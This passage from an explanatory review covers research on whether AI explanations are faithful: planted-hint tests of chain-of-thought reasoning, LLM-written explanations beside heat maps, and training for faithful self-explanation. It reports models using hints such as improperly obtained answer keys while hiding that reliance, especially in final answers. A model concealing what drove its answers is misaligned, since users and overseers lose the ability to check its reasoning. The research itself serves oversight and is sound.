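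Young ran a similar test with 498 questions on 12 models with publicly available weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, but rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for acknowledging them.

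The results also depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
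| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they acknowledged relying on the professor's opinion only about half the time. Models are least open about social pressure by the main judge's figures, yet the second method's figures show a professor's opinion as the influence they disclose most often. A single faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the researcher specifies what counts as acknowledging a hint.

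A simple keyword search found that the models also mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. Brevity could explain some of the gap, because an answer is usually a short summary, but a user who reads only the answer will miss the hint's influence either way.

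This kind of test detects only influences that a researcher has thought to plant and that are strong enough to change the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. By late 2026, frontier models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning, a risk to oversight that the UK's AI Security Institute had raised earlier that year.

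### Adding a written account to a heat map

Language models can also add written explanations to heat maps. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with the help of an image classifier. Each participant used two kinds of explanation, a Grad-CAM heat map alone and a heat map with a written explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and saw both right and wrong predictions.

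The written explanations made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but no more accurate overall. People were also more likely to accept wrong predictions that came with an explanation. As in the *Frogger* studies, a separate model wrote the explanations. This model, GPT-4o, could describe features typical of a breed whether or not the classifier had used them.

Experts may be harder to persuade. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research at MIT, Stanford and Columbia that compared heat maps, similar images and plain-language explanations for skin diseases. Digital Health Insights, apparently covering the same research, reports that clinicians tended to resist written explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. The clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with these explanations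 and by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The explanations also brought the clinicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which is useful if it helps them decide when to get a second opinion.

### Are unfaithful reasons acceptable?

Ehsan and colleagues argue that people already accept each other's after-the-fact reasons as giving some insight into another mind, so a machine's reasons can be useful too. A machine's reasons can also be a starting point for checking. If GPT-4o writes that a dog has a curled tail, the reader can look at the photograph to check. A developer can edit the tail, like the shadow on the roof, to see whether it affected the classifier's output. The two checks can easily give different results, since the tail may be curled but have no effect on the output.

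*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent reason can suggest a hypothesis or help people communicate, but argues that a plausible reason is no evidence of what produced a decision. It cites the choice-blindness experiments as a warning from human psychology. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on misleading patterns. This would matter for a model like the classifier that identified nurses by their hairstyles.

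The evidence on persuasion is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* varied how persuasive the explanations were and found no meaningful difference in people's accuracy. So the harm may come less from very persuasive arguments than from any fluent explanation beside a wrong answer.

Both camps could accept a reason that somebody has checked, but much of their disagreement is about whether anyone will check it. The dog-breed experiment is discouraging because participants had the photograph in front of them, and the explanations still led them to accept more wrong answers. It would be safer for developers to first test which kinds of statement match the classifier's behaviour, and show users only those.

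### Tying the words to the computation

One method, described in *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026), finds the internal features that matter most to a classifier's decision and translates them into words. Yamauchi notes that general image-and-language models can describe a picture but were not designed to explain another classifier's decision. For the dogs, Yamauchi's method would at least make the explanation depend on the classifier. The translation could still be wrong, so a developer would need to test it by changing the feature it names.

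Another approach restricts what the model can use. Some of the systems in *ERASER* have one network that selects an excerpt from a text and another that makes the prediction from the excerpt alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these excerpts as faithful by design because the second network never receives the other words. But information could still leak through the choice of excerpt.

A third approach is to train a language model to give more faithful explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on constructed explanations that score higher on faithfulness tests than the model's own. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, make the test part of the training. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the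 model has to choose whether he wants to be helpful or take the credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the word if it changes the answer from "helpful" to "credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

The model gets a reward of 1 when it mentions a word that changed its answer or leaves out a word that didn't, and 0 otherwise. It writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. To measure progress, Cheah and colleagues calculate the correlation, across many questions, between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If inserted words change 50 of 100 answers, a model that mentions the word in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the 50 where the answer didn't change scores 0.6. A model that mentions every inserted word scores 0.

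Training raised the scores for inserted words from near zero to 0.54 for a small Llama model and 0.40 for a small Qwen model. The researchers also trained versions of the models just to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a word had changed their answer. These versions learned this about equally well, but still mostly failed to mention the word's influence when explaining their answers. Apparently a model can learn to recognise what affected its answer without learning to disclose it.

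The scores for another kind of hint, such as a teacher's opinion, were apparently higher, at 0.66 and 0.61. But the paper gives the same scores for the versions trained to answer "yes" or "no", so one pair may be a mistake.

The measure also has problems. Software counts any appearance of the inserted word as a mention, so an explanation that denied that "secretly" made any difference would count as disclosing its influence. Before training began, the researchers identified which words were influential, but the models' decisions may have changed during training. Some of the improvement could therefore come from changes in the answers rather than better explanations.

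The training carried over to new datasets but only weakly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, the Llama model scored just 0.18 on hints about other people's opinions, and the Qwen model showed no similar gain. Developers would probably have to train a model separately for each kind of influence they want it to disclose, and this wouldn't help with influences they haven't thought of.
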